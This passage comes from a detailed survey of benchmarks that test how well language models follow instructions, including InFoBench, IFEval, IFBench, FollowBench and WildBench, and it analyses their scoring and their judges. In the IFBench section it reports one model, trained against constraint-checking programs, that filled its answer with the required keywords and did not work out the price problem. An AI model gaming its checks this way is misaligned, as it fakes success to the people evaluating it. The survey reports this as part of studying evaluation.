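| WizardLM test set | 216 | 3 | 1% |
| Vicuna | 80 | 0 | 0% |

This supports part of the charge. Very few of the Self-Instruct instructions need expert knowledge. But the WizardLM items, which were supposed to correct the problem, did no better. The difference between eight items and three could easily be due to chance, so it would be wrong to conclude that the Self-Instruct test set is the harder one. (The table covers only the top level, and perhaps not all of it: elsewhere, Ye and colleagues count 170 expert-level items.)

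The two measures can conflict because they define difficulty differently. A rater who counts complexity would probably give the final version of the sea poem a high score, but it would be near the bottom of FLASK's scale because writing it takes no special knowledge. The reverse is true of the Self-Instruct item that asks for a translation of a logical formula. It has only one condition, but someone who had never studied logic would struggle to meet it.

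FLASK also provides a separate test of whether WizardLM overtakes ChatGPT on harder items. It compares the 13-billion-parameter WizardLM with GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. GPT-4 scored the responses from 1 to 5 on each relevant skill.

| Skill | WizardLM, all items | GPT-3.5, all items | WizardLM, hard set | GPT-3.5, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical correctness | 2.70 | 3.77 | 1.46 | 2.30 |
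| Factuality | 3.38 | 3.90 | 2.44 | 3.15 |
| Comprehension | 3.62 | 3.98 | 3.08 | 3.47 |
| Insightfulness | 3.04 | 3.28 | 2.50 | 3.42 |
| Awareness of its own limits | 3.88 | 3.77 | 3.84 | 3.16 |

GPT-3.5 did better than WizardLM on 10 of the 12 skills in the hard set. WizardLM led only on awareness of its own limits and on harmlessness. Each skill's average covers only the items labeled with that skill, which can be a small part of the 89, and GPT-4 has biases as a judge. Still, these results are a second reason to doubt the reversal in the human comparison, at least where the difficulty comes from knowledge.

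The gap in logical correctness was smaller on the hard set, at 0.84 points compared with 1.07. WizardLM's average of 1.46 is close to the minimum score of 1, so it had little room to fall further. A test can fail to separate models because it is too hard for them, as well as because it is too easy.

Better evidence that easy items hide differences between models comes from Ye and colleagues' tests of Tülu at four sizes, from 7 to 65 billion parameters. The larger versions came closer to GPT-3.5 on level 1 items, but the gap was wider on harder items. Someone who tested only on simple everyday requests would have concluded that the largest Tülu had nearly caught up. The ranking didn't change with difficulty, and the researchers had no model of their own in the comparison.

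### InsTag and the number of intentions

Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *#InsTag*, took an approach closer to counting conditions. They had ChatGPT tag every request with its subjects and intentions. They defined a dataset's complexity as the average number of tags per request, and its diversity as the share of all known tags that appear in the dataset.

One of their examples, "List 3 breakfast foods that are healthy", gets three tags: food recommendation, quantity and health. These correspond fairly well to what a response has to do, which is to name breakfast foods, give three of them and choose healthy ones.

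ChatGPT made up its own tags and produced more than 100,000 different ones. Lu and colleagues dropped tags that appeared fewer than 20 times and merged variants such as "information_retrieval" and "information retrieve", which left 6,587 tags. GPT-4 then checked 2,000 tagged requests and rated all the tags appropriate in 96% of them. In a much smaller sample, at least two of three human annotators approved the tags in every case.

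Lu and colleagues applied the tags to 17 training datasets. The Evol-Instruct rewrite of Alpaca's data had more tags per request than the original and covered a larger share of the tags. Since both versions started from the same data, the rewriting seems to have added variety as well as complexity.

But tag counts are a rough measure. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that ChatGPT misses some tags and that the cleaning removes others. A tag can also refer to a subject, which may not make the instruction any harder. A very difficult instruction, such as "Prove Fermat's last theorem", would probably get no more tags than the breakfast request.

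To test whether complexity matters for training, they selected ten sets of 6,000 examples, averaging from 6.7 to 16.6 tags per request, and trained a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on each. Scores on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades the answers, tended to rise with the number of tags, although small differences in tag count had no clear effect. All ten models beat one trained on a random selection averaging about 4.5 tags per request. But the ten sets contained every known tag, while the random selection contained only 72% of them, so greater diversity may explain some of the advantage.

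Ye and colleagues found less benefit from difficult training data. They sampled 200 instructions from each of several datasets and rated Alpaca's as relatively easy, those in the ShareGPT conversations used to train Vicuna as moderate, and Evol-Instruct's as the hardest. Yet LLaMA 13B performed about equally well after training on ShareGPT or Evol-Instruct, which they presented as evidence against the WizardLM paper's claim that complex instructions matter. The two findings are compatible if complexity helps only up to a certain level, since ShareGPT's requests already have many more tags than Alpaca's.

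### Where the measures agree

All the measures rate Alpaca's training data as easier or simpler than the data Evol-Instruct made from it. The agreement is fairly convincing because the measures assess different properties: how difficult an instruction looks, how much knowledge it needs and how many intentions it contains. It would be more convincing if the raters had not all been OpenAI models, which might all tend to rate longer instructions as harder.

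The evidence is less clear for the test sets. InsTag covers only training data, and the WizardLM figure and the list of sources for FLASK's hard set conflict on whether WizardLM's 218 items are harder than Self-Instruct's 252. Both are consistent with the Self-Instruct test set being easy in absolute terms, as is InstructGPT-003's high score in the original evaluation. There is therefore a good case that the 252 instructions are too easy for strong models, but the claim that the WizardLM items are a harder replacement depends mostly on ChatGPT's ratings.

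## InFoBench, which counted the constraints in the 252 instructions

The WizardLM researchers had ChatGPT rate each instruction's difficulty, while Qin, Song and colleagues (2024), in *INFOBENCH*, counted its requirements. They listed what each of the 252 Self-Instruct test instructions requires of a response, 690 requirements in total, and called this collection the Easy Set. Then they wrote 248 instructions of their own, with 1,560 requirements, and called these the Hard Set. The two sets make up InFoBench, which appeared in January 2024.

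### Requirements and their types

Each requirement is a question a judge can answer yes or no. The request for a questionnaire to help hotel guests write reviews has three: Is the text a questionnaire? Is it designed for hotel guests? Is it helpful for writing hotel reviews?

A related Hard Set item asks for ten one-sentence hotel reviews from ten customers, five positive and five negative. Each must begin with "CUSTOMER" and the customer's number, and a two-sentence summary must follow. This item has eight requirements:

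1. The text includes hotel reviews.
2. There are exactly ten, from ten different customers.
3. Each review is one sentence long.
4. Five are positive and five are negative.
5. Each begins with the right prefix.
6. A summary follows the reviews.
7. The summary has two sentences.
8. The summary captures the overall sentiment and key points.

One expert wrote each instruction and its questions, and another checked them until both agreed that the instruction sounded natural and that each question was clear and covered a single point. Some questions still cover several points. One asks whether a described painting includes at least two types of trees, a body of water and a mountain range, so a description that lacks only the mountains gets the same "no" as one that lacks all three.

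Qin and colleagues also labelled every requirement with one or more of five constraint types:

| Type | What it governs | Example | Easy Set labels | Hard Set labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Topics and details | Mention the main characters in Harry Potter | 517 (65%) | 878 (40%) |
| Format | The form of the response | Write a sonnet | 167 (21%) | 627 (29%) |
| Number | Lengths and quantities | Give three arguments for renewable energy | 8 (1%) | 411 (19%) |
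| Style | Tone and audience | Write for young readers | 52 (7%) | 138 (6%) |
| Linguistic | Grammar, vocabulary and dialect | Use Victorian English | 48 (6%) | 120 (6%) |

Labels outnumber requirements because one requirement can have up to three labels. For example, a request for a critique of Van Gogh's *Starry Night* limits both the content and the format. The boundaries between types are not sharp, so someone could reasonably file Victorian English under style.

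### Adding up the answers

The benchmark's score is the Decomposed Requirements Following Ratio (DRFR), the share of all requirements that a model's responses meet. If instruction $i$ has $m_i$ requirements, and $r_{i,j}$ is 1 when the response meets requirement $j$ and 0 when it doesn't, then

$$\text{DRFR} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} r_{i,j}}{\sum_i m_i}.$$

InFoBench gives no partial credit within a requirement. If one of the ten hotel reviews has two sentences, the answer to the question about sentence length is no.

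Suppose a model meets all three requirements of the questionnaire item and six of the eight for the hotel reviews. Its DRFR is $9/11$, or about 0.82. Averaging the scores for the two instructions gives $(1 + 0.75)/2 = 0.875$. If a response counts only when it meets every requirement, the model scores 0.5. Because the score depends on the method, a paper has to state which one it uses.

DRFR gives more weight to instructions with more requirements. The Hard Set has slightly fewer instructions than the Easy Set but 69% of the requirements, so it largely determines a model's overall score.

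Requirements within an instruction also tend to fail together. A model that writes only nine hotel reviews, five positive and four negative, fails both the requirement for ten reviews and the requirement for an even split. If it omits the summary, it loses three points. DRFR therefore depends on both how many mistakes the model made and how finely the experts divided each instruction.

### GPT-4 as the judge

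To find an affordable judge, Qin and colleagues took 25 instructions from each set and collected responses from five models, ranging from Alpaca 7B to GPT-4. Three language-processing experts answered every question about the responses, and the majority answer became the reference. The researchers then measured how often crowdworkers and GPT-4 matched it:

| Judge | Cost | Time | Match on Easy Set | Match on Hard Set |
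|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three experts | \$1,416 | 24 hours | – | – |
| Crowdworkers, by majority | \$188 | 36 hours | 90% | 81% |
| GPT-4 | \$19 | 1 hour | 93% | 87% |

GPT-4 was cheaper and more accurate than the crowdworkers, so the researchers used it to judge the rest of the benchmark. They gave it the input, the response and one question at a time, and kept its earlier answers in the conversation. They left out the instruction because they assumed that the questions already covered all its requirements.

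GPT-4's answers were 89% accurate overall, but when Qin and colleagues used them to decide which of two responses to an instruction was better, the result matched the experts' judgment only 59% of the time. Most of the disagreements involved a tie in either GPT-4's result or the experts', but not both. GPT-4 reversed the experts' order in only 3% of comparisons, all of them on the Hard Set.

In the examples from the paper's error analysis, GPT-4 was always too lenient. When a model asked to write an eviction notice for a tenant called John Smith only repeated the instruction in the past tense, GPT-4 agreed that the notice included the tenant's name. In another example, GPT-4 accepted a 17-character string as having exactly 20 characters. The paper also shows that GPT-4 sometimes wrongly answered no. If leniency is the more common mistake, though, published DRFR scores are somewhat too high.

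DRFR also does not measure whether a response is true, a limitation Qin and colleagues list, so a response with invented Spotify links could still get a perfect score.

### Simplicity

Qin and colleagues considered the 252 instructions too simple to distinguish between modern models, too limited in their constraints, and too often ambiguous.

The counts support the criticism that the Self-Instruct instructions are simple. Instructions in the Easy Set average 17.8 words and 2.74 requirements, compared with 59.3 words and 6.29 requirements in the Hard Set. The word counts seem to exclude the inputs, which can be long in the Self-Instruct items, but the difference in requirements is large enough to support the criticism by itself.

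Qin and colleagues then tested six models on all 500 instructions. They used a March 2023 version of GPT-4 as the main judge and repeated the scoring with a November 2023 version.

| Model | Easy Set, older judge | Hard Set, older judge | Easy Set, newer judge | Hard Set, newer judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 90.1 | 89.1 | 85.7 | 85.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 90.4 | 85.1 | 82.5 | 81.2 |
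| Claude 2.1 | 82.9 | 87.9 | 77.5 | 81.9 |
| Gemini Pro | 87.3 | 84.9 | 79.7 | 80.2 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 89.6 | 82.1 | 84.5 | 77.6 |
| Vicuna 13B | 86.1 | 75.0 | 79.1 | 69.5 |

With the older judge, the models' scores span 7.5 points on the Easy Set and 14.1 on the Hard Set. Claude's low score accounts for much of the Easy Set range, where the other five models are within 4.3 points of each other. Someone who tested only on the 252 instructions might therefore conclude that Vicuna 13B had nearly caught up with GPT-4, but it is 14 points behind on the Hard Set.

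GPT-3.5 even comes out ahead of GPT-4 on the Easy Set, but its lead of 0.3 points amounts to two requirements out of 690. With the newer judge, GPT-4 leads by 3.2 points. The order of the six models on the Hard Set is the same with both judges, which is a good sign for that set. (The newer judge is also the top-scoring model, and its own responses lost the fewest points when it took over the judging, so it may favour itself a little.)

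A rough calculation gives a similar result. If every requirement were an independent trial, chance could easily produce a gap between two models of three to four points on the Easy Set and two to three points on the Hard Set. With the older judge, 7 of the 15 pairs of models differ by more than that on the Easy Set, compared with 13 on the Hard Set. Requirements from the same instruction tend to fail together, so chance can produce larger gaps than this calculation assumes. This affects the Hard Set more, so its true advantage in separating models is smaller than 13 to 7.

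The Hard Set is harder mainly because its instructions contain more requirements. GPT-4 met 90.1% of the requirements in the Easy Set and 89.1% in the Hard Set, so the individual requirements were about equally difficult for it. If its failures were independent, GPT-4 would fully satisfy about 75% of instructions with the Easy Set's average of 2.74 requirements, but only 48% of those with the Hard Set's average of 6.29. Both figures are probably too low because failures tend to cluster, but a user who needs every requirement met would still notice a much bigger difference between the sets than the DRFR scores suggest.

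Claude 2.1 comes last on the Easy Set but second on the Hard Set according to both judges, so the sets must differ in more than difficulty. A model that was simply worse than the others at easy requests should not do better than most of them at hard ones. Qin and colleagues don't explain this result, but it suggests that the two sets measure partly different abilities, so the Hard Set can't fully replace the 252 instructions.

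### Variety of constraints and of subjects

The criticism about constraint types has the strongest evidence. About two-thirds of the Easy Set's labels are for content. Two labels drawn at random would be of different types 52% of the time in the Easy Set and 71% in the Hard Set.

Most of this difference comes from number constraints, which rise from 8 labels to 411. These constraints on length and quantity are the main reason the Hard Set is more varied. It also has more style and linguistic constraints, but their shares are slightly smaller.

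All six models did best on content and style constraints, less well on format, and worst on number and linguistic constraints. Those last two types account for 7% of the labels in the Easy Set and 24% in the Hard Set, so the 252 instructions mostly test what the models were already good at. The instructions also can't measure how well a model handles number constraints, because there are only eight number labels and one requirement can change the result by 12.5 percentage points.

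Scores on the Hard Set's number constraints are a problem because GPT-4 is bad at checking them. One item asks for double-stranded DNA with 24 bases in each strand and equal numbers of the four bases (A, C, G and T). In every block of six in the first strand, A and G should dominate the first three places, and C and T the last three. The experts found that none of the six models followed either rule about blocks. A first strand that alternates AGACTC and GAGTCT meets all the conditions, though Qin and colleagues thought they might be somewhat contradictory.

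The older GPT-4 judge, however, accepted five of the six responses as following the rule about A and G. It also marked the strands from GPT-3.5 and Claude as having unequal numbers of the four bases, although both have six of each. In total, it disagreed with the experts on 13 of 36 answers, while the newer judge disagreed with them on seven. The experts gave GPT-4's response three points out of six and GPT-3.5's four, but the older judge gave them five and four, which put the wrong response ahead. This item is an extreme case, but it shows that adding number constraints to a test can also add scoring errors.

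The low linguistic scores may be a poor guide to how well models follow ordinary requests, such as writing in the past tense or avoiding jargon. One Hard Set item asks for a sentence about the plot of Star Wars in which each word begins with the last letter of the word before, and the first letters cover the whole alphabet. This requires words that end in letters such as J and Q, and English has very few of them. No model managed it, and few users would ask for it. Qin and colleagues suspect that unusual constraints like this one explain the poor linguistic results.

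The 252 instructions seem varied enough in subject matter. Qin and colleagues count 71 domains in the Easy Set and 72 in the Hard Set, which covers subjects from biology and law to travel planning. Subject also made little difference to scores on the Hard Set, where each model except Vicuna scored about the same in all seven main categories. More subjects would therefore probably not have made the 252 a much better test, though more kinds of constraint might have.

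However, the two domain counts may not be comparable. The paper adds them to get 143, which implies that the sets have no domains in common. That would be surprising if both were sorted by subject. The 71 may instead be the number of apps and websites that inspired the Self-Instruct items.

*FireBench* (2026), a benchmark for business uses of language models, argues that InFoBench and similar tests mainly target linguistic or stylistic constraints in free-form responses. By InFoBench's own labels, those two types make up only 12% of its constraints, so the description is not very accurate. The objection about free-form responses is fairer, because businesses that feed a model's output into other software need strict formats and a fixed order, which asking for a sonnet or a bulleted list tests poorly.

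### Ambiguity

Qin and colleagues give the requirement that the hotel questionnaire be "helpful" as an example of ambiguity. The tuned GPT-3 responded with a single question about front desk service. A generous judge could answer yes to all three of InFoBench's questions about this response. A strict judge might say that one question is not a questionnaire and doesn't help anyone write a review, which would leave one point out of three.

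If the 252 instructions were more ambiguous than the Hard Set, judges should disagree about them more. The three experts had rated the responses to the 50 sampled instructions in two ways, first with an overall score from 1 to 5 and then by answering the yes-or-no questions. For each instruction, Qin and colleagues compared the five models' responses in pairs and recorded whether each expert's ratings favoured one response or made them equal. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters:

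| Method | Easy Set | Hard Set |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score from 1 to 5 | 0.241 | 0.302 |
| DRFR | 0.537 | 0.493 |

With DRFR, the experts agreed slightly more on the Easy Set. GPT-4 and the crowdworkers also matched the experts more often there. Taken at face value, these results contradict the criticism.

But neither result measures ambiguity alone. The kappa figures measure agreement on whole responses, and a Hard Set response has more than twice as many questions on which experts can differ. If two experts agree on any one question 90% of the time, they will agree on all of three questions 73% of the time, but on all of six only 53% of the time. Agreement was only slightly lower on the Hard Set, so its individual questions may well have been clearer.

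GPT-4's accuracy partly reflects how hard a requirement is to check. GPT-4 got "exactly 20 characters" wrong, for example, even though the requirement is clear. The Hard Set has far more requirements of this kind, so lower accuracy there doesn't mean its wording is less clear.

Some of the evidence supports the criticism. When the experts gave only an overall score, they agreed less on the Easy Set than on the Hard Set. Replacing that score with yes-or-no questions raised kappa by 0.30 on the Easy Set and 0.19 on the Hard Set, although the paper's introduction says the benefit is greatest on the Hard Set. Plausibly, the 252 instructions leave much unspecified, and whoever writes the questions decides much of it for the judges. For instance, none of the questions for the hotel item covers whether the questionnaire has more than one question, so a judge who cares about this has to consider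 it when answering a different question.

Across all 500 instructions, switching to the newer of the two GPT-4 judges lowered the six models' scores by an average of 6.2 points on the Easy Set and 4.7 on the Hard Set. The choice of judge therefore affected Easy Set scores somewhat more, which is another clue that the set's requirements may be vaguer.

With only 25 human-rated instructions from each set, a kappa difference of 0.044 could easily be due to chance. Two or three unusually vague items in either sample might have reversed it. The claim that the 252 instructions are more ambiguous than the Hard Set is unproven, and the best direct evidence leans slightly against it. The Hard Set has ambiguous questions too. Whether a summary captures the "key points" of ten hotel reviews is as much a matter of opinion as whether a questionnaire is helpful. For about 30% to 40% of the sampled questions,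 an expert dissented on at least two of the five models' responses.

Vague requirements can still be appropriate in a benchmark, because people do ask for helpful questionnaires and appealing titles. A benchmark without such requests would be easier to score but less like real use.

### Scores from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use InFoBench, mostly to compare ways of training small models. *IF-RewardBench* (2026), a test of model judges, takes 21 of its instructions from InFoBench.

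The most useful recent results come from *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), which gives separate scores for the two sets. Its researchers automated something close to InFoBench's decomposition. A large model wrote a checklist for each of 130,000 user requests, and a judge, sometimes helped by a small program for things like counting letters, scored pairs of responses against it. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a tuned model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to prefer the higher-scoring responses. They compared this with several other kinds of training:

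| Model | Easy Set | Hard Set | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 89.3 | 86.4 | 87.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 82.7 | 76.0 | 78.1 |
| The same, trained to imitate a 72B model | 79.9 | 70.6 | 73.5 |
| The same, trained on a judge's overall scores | 81.0 | 73.9 | 76.1 |
| The same, trained with the reward model Skywork | 81.0 | 82.4 | 82.0 |
| The same, trained with the reward model ArmoRM | 84.2 | 83.1 | 83.5 |
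| The same, trained with checklists | 84.2 | 84.0 | 84.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B before instruction tuning | 68.8 | 77.4 | 74.8 |

The Hard Set separates the tuned versions of this model much better than the Easy Set's 252 instructions do. The versions' scores span 13.4 points on the Hard Set and 4.3 on the Easy Set. Checklist training added 8 points on the Hard Set but 1.5 points, or about ten requirements, on the Easy Set. Researchers who tested only on the 252 instructions could easily have missed the improvement.

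The last row of the table is a reason not to trust the Hard Set too much. Qwen2.5-7B scored 77.4 on it before instruction tuning and 76.0 after. It would be very surprising if tuning had made the model worse at following complicated instructions. On IFEval, where a program checks the constraints, the share of prompts the model fully satisfied rose from 30.5% to 72.5%. The tuned model is also 14 points ahead on the Easy Set. The Easy Set result is therefore more believable here than the Hard Set result, although the Easy Set is supposedly the weaker test.

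Scores also depend heavily on the set-up. *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models* (2025), which used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge, reports an overall score of 85.6 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 71.2 for the much smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The 7B model's score is 7.5 points higher than in the checklist study, a larger difference than the overall gain from checklist training.

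*Counterfactual Constraint-Conditioned On-Policy Distillation for Multi-Constraint Instruction Following* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of only 37.0 for the same 1.5-billion-parameter model. The paper counts a response only if it meets every requirement, as in the strictest version of the hotel example. It also uses a newer model, GPT-5.4 mini, as the judge, because OpenAI has deprecated the GPT-4 versions that the benchmark specified. Nobody can now reproduce the 2024 scores exactly, and a reader who sees 71 in one paper and 37 in another could easily mistake a change in scoring for a difference between models.

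Strict scoring leaves much more room for improvement. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a newer model, scored 55.3 in the same study. Zheng, Yu and colleagues trained versions of it with different methods, and these scored between 54.3 and 58.9. With 500 instructions, a spread of under five points is too small to rank the versions confidently. Their own method had the highest average across seven benchmarks, but on InFoBench it scored 57.4, slightly below its teacher's 57.7. The gap between models of different sizes is much clearer, with a 7-billion-parameter teacher scoring 52.1 and the best 1.5-billion-parameter student scoring 46.4.

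Ordinary DRFR scores also differ with model size. In *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Post-Training*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and used it to teach an 8-billion-parameter one. The teacher scored 90.3 overall, and the three students scored between 80.3 and 81.6, depending on the method. The student with the highest InFoBench score had the lowest IFEval score, at 63.6 compared with 69.5 for ordinary fine-tuning. A lead of just over one point on InFoBench is therefore weak evidence that a model follows instructions better in general.

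The Hard Set can thus still distinguish small models from large ones and detect large effects of training in models of about 7 billion parameters. It is probably much less useful for the strongest models. GPT-4 met 89% of its requirements in the 2024 study, and an open 70-billion-parameter model now scores about 90% on the two sets combined. Some of the remaining failures come from vague questions, mistaken judges and tasks like the Star Wars sentence, so the best models can improve by less than the remaining ten points. Scoring whole instructions instead of single requirements would leave these models more room to improve, but one wrong "no" on a faulty question would then fail the entire response.

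## Later benchmarks built around constraints and real requests

InFoBench's Hard Set has more constraints than the 252 Self-Instruct instructions do, but experts still invented the requests and a model still judged the responses. Other researchers, some working at about the same time, built benchmarks that score responses with programs, vary the number of constraints, or start from real requests.

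### Constraints that a program can check

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a benchmark that uses 25 kinds of constraint a short program can check, such as a minimum number of words, a required keyword or a ban on commas. It avoids questions on which two judges can reasonably disagree, such as whether a response has a funny tone. Its 541 prompts contain about 1.5 constraints each on average.

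To write the prompts, the researchers added one to three randomly chosen constraints to a simple request. They used a language model to remove illogical combinations and vary the wording, then edited the results by hand. One item asks who built the first artificial ice rink, where and when, in fewer than 487 words. The sample response names John Gamgee, London and 1876 in about a dozen words. The program checks only the length, so a response with the wrong name would also pass. The limit is also strange because the question can be answered in far fewer than 487 words.

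Even these checks have doubtful cases. If an email must end with a particular sentence and the model puts that sentence in bold, an exact comparison fails because of the extra asterisks. IFEval therefore has a strict score and a loose one. For the loose score, the program also tries the response without its bold and italic marks, without its first line, without its last line, and with every combination of these changes. The response passes if any of the eight versions does. The loose score accepts the email, but it can also accept a response that exceeds its word limit. GPT-4 met every constraint in 76.9% of prompts by the strict score and 79.3% by the loose one.

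IFEval soon became too easy. By 2025 many leading models scored above 80%, including some with only 2 billion parameters, according to Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*. Developers had been training on synthetic instructions with constraints of the same 25 kinds. Pyatkin and colleagues therefore made IFBench, which has 58 new kinds of constraint and 300 prompts. They added most of the constraints to unreleased requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. One item asks for the national animal of the United States, with the letters of the answer in reverse order. GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet scored below 50%. (Another benchmark from 2025, also called IFBench, tests model judges.)

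Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models had overfitted to IFEval. They are probably right, but scores may also have dropped because they chose the new constraints to be challenging. Alternating between words with odd and even numbers of syllables is harder than avoiding commas, whether or not a model has been trained on it. One of their training experiments is more convincing. They trained some models on different numerical ranges from those in the test, such as 20 to 40 sentences in training and 1 to 20 in the test. These models consistently scored lower on IFEval than models trained on the test's own range. A model that had properly learned to count sentences should not have had this problem.

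They also trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 with reinforcement learning, using the checking programs for the reward. In a second version, a reward model also scored the general quality of each response.

| Model | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Trained with checking programs | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Trained with checking programs and a reward model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

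The first version became much better at following constraints but much worse at AlpacaEval's general requests. One overtrained model's response shows how this can happen. The prompt was a mathematics problem about the best price for a shop's flowers, but it also required at least 972 words, six highlighted sections, the word "interview" at least five times, and several other unrelated keywords, including "shoulder". The model filled its response with the keywords, repeated in bold, instead of working out the price. A program that checks only the constraints would give this response a high score.

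Adding the reward model recovered most of the loss on AlpacaEval but erased most of the gain on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues acknowledge that their constraints can seem unnatural or contrived, because many conditions users set are hard to check.

### Adding and combining constraints

*FollowBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) starts from a simple request and adds one constraint at a time, up to five. One item asks for five film recommendations, then for five Chinese films, then for five Chinese films released before 1990. The benchmark's 820 instructions include constraints on content, situation, style and format, as well as constraints that the model must infer from examples. To keep the starting requests varied, the researchers aimed for a ROUGE-L score below 0.7 between any two of them, the same limit as in the Self-Instruct filter.

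Programs score the tasks with definite answers, and GPT-4 judges the rest. GPT-4's prompt includes every earlier version of the instruction to show which constraint each step added. In 100 sampled cases, its verdicts matched the majority of three experts 88% of the time, compared with 79% without the earlier versions. The researchers also tried a standard prompt that asks for an overall score out of 10, and counted anything above 5 as meeting all the constraints. Agreement fell to 67%, so a general quality score is a poor guide to whether a response follows the instruction.

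The table shows how often a response met every constraint:

| Model | One constraint | Three constraints | Five constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 84.7% | 70.8% | 61.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 80.3% | 68.6% | 53.2% |
| Vicuna 13B | 71.2% | 49.6% | 34.0% |
| Vicuna 7B | 60.8% | 42.2% | 23.9% |

On FollowBench, GPT-4's lead over Vicuna 13B grows from 13.5 points to 27.9 as constraints are added. Most FollowBench items keep the same starting request throughout, whereas InFoBench's two sets differ in many ways besides their number of constraints. FollowBench is therefore better evidence that a test with few constraints can hide differences between models. Scores also depend on which constraint is added, since GPT-4 did slightly better with four constraints (73.9%) than with three.

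Instructions can also combine constraints in more complex ways than a simple list. *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2024) presents ComplexBench, which includes constraints that apply together, tasks that the model must do in order, branches where a condition decides what to do, and nested combinations of these. One item asks for an introduction to the *Mona Lisa*, in English if the painting shows an animal and in Chinese otherwise, so the answer should be in Chinese.

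A model that ignored the condition and happened to write in Chinese would also pass. Wen and colleagues therefore made more versions of such items with changed conditions, so that each branch is correct equally often. With two branches, a model that always takes the first is right only half the time.

ComplexBench has 1,150 instructions with about 4.2 constraints each. It scores responses with both a program and a model judge, which other benchmarks often use separately. For scoring questions about things like length and keywords, a model finds the relevant part of the response and the program checks it. The model judge answers the remaining questions.

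Wen and colleagues also looked at whether people need such instructions by sampling 300 everyday requests and 300 business or research requests from a chat service with more than a million daily users. The everyday requests combined constraints in fairly simple ways that existing benchmarks already covered. Branches and nested conditions came mainly from the professional requests, so a test of everyday requests like the Self-Instruct ones doesn't lose much by leaving them out.

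An easier way to get more constraints is to have a model write them. *XIFBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) drew an easy set of 93 instructions from AlpacaEval and the WizardLM and LIMA test sets. GPT-4o then generated constraints and added between one and five to each instruction, which produced 465 harder ones. The easy instructions have 2.9 requirements on average, close to the 2.74 that InFoBench's experts counted in the Self-Instruct test set, and the harder ones have 5.0. This method can make almost any simple test harder, but it doesn't ensure that the constraints are ones users would set.

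Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, criticise IFEval for constraints with little relevance to real use, such as a set number of words in capitals. Their own benchmark, MOSAIC, gives a model a business task, such as writing a marketing email for wireless earbuds, with up to 20 constraints from a list of 21. Most of these are requests a company might well make, such as a consistent tone or a reason for every claim, but the combinations are less natural. Few companies would want the body of a text both in two or three paragraphs and as lists, yet a random choice of 20 constraints includes both requirements about 90% of the time.

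### Requests that people really made

Ferraz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Self-Correction with DECRIM*, built RealInstruct from the opening messages of conversations that users shared on the website ShareGPT. They kept only requests that included constraints and did not involve coding. GPT-4 split each request into a task and its constraints, and people checked the 302 requests in the test set, which average 3.5 constraints each. One user wanted a Twitter post that made fun of humanity in a funny and mean tone, promoted AI, had a holiday theme and used no hashtags. All four models in the example, including GPT-4 Turbo, added hashtags.

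Only 6.3% of the constraints in RealInstruct match one of IFEval's 25 types, and 11 of those types never appear. Some of the mismatch may arise because RealInstruct leaves out coding requests, where strict formats are probably more common. Even so, a high IFEval score is only indirect evidence of how well a model follows most of the constraints users set.

Ferraz and colleagues also estimate that only about 30% of real requests have any constraints. They count conditions separately from the main task, so this figure isn't comparable with InFoBench's counts. If the estimate is roughly right, the Self-Instruct test set's low number of constraints may still reflect what people ask, though it makes the set a weak test of following constraints. Even GPT-4, a strong model at the time, missed at least one constraint in more than 21% of the RealInstruct requests.

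Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024) built *WildBench* from 1,024 tasks taken from more than a million WildChat conversations, partly because they were dissatisfied with AlpacaEval. More than half of AlpacaEval's 805 instructions are requests for information, while only 6% involve coding and 3% mathematics. More than 20 are requests for a recipe. AlpacaEval requests average 165 characters, compared with 979 for WildBench. Lin and colleagues cite a question about the capital of Australia as an example of how simple AlpacaEval can be.

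One WildBench item asks for an essay of more than 1,200 words on the G20 summit's effects on the world economy and the role of young people, with poetic language, a large vocabulary, plenty of data and references to ancient Indian history. For each task, two models helped write a checklist of five to ten questions, which people reviewed. GPT-4 Turbo uses the checklist but still gives an overall score or picks the better of two responses, so a response can miss one condition with little effect on the result.

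The criticism of AlpacaEval's task mix is fair, although 20 recipes are only about 2.5% of the total. The comparison of difficulty is less fair because WildBench is harder partly by design. Lin and colleagues kept the mix of task types close to WildChat's, but they discarded tasks that three models all rated easy. They also removed requests of fewer than 10 tokens, which would probably have excluded the question about Australia even though a real user might well ask it. The comparison therefore can't show whether AlpacaEval is easier than real requests in general. The figures also cover all 805 instructions, not just the Self-Instruct portion.

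WildBench seems to rank strong models better than AlpacaEval does. On the top models, its single-response scores had a correlation of 0.95 with Chatbot Arena ratings and its pairwise scores had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.89 for AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate.

### Long instructions for agents

An agent is a model that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Its developer usually writes a system prompt, a set of instructions that apply to every user's request. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2025) built the AgentIF benchmark by combining the system prompts of 50 agents, including the coding tool Cursor, with user requests. The resulting 707 instructions average 1,723 words and 11.9 constraints, while the Self-Instruct test instructions average about 18 words, not counting their inputs.

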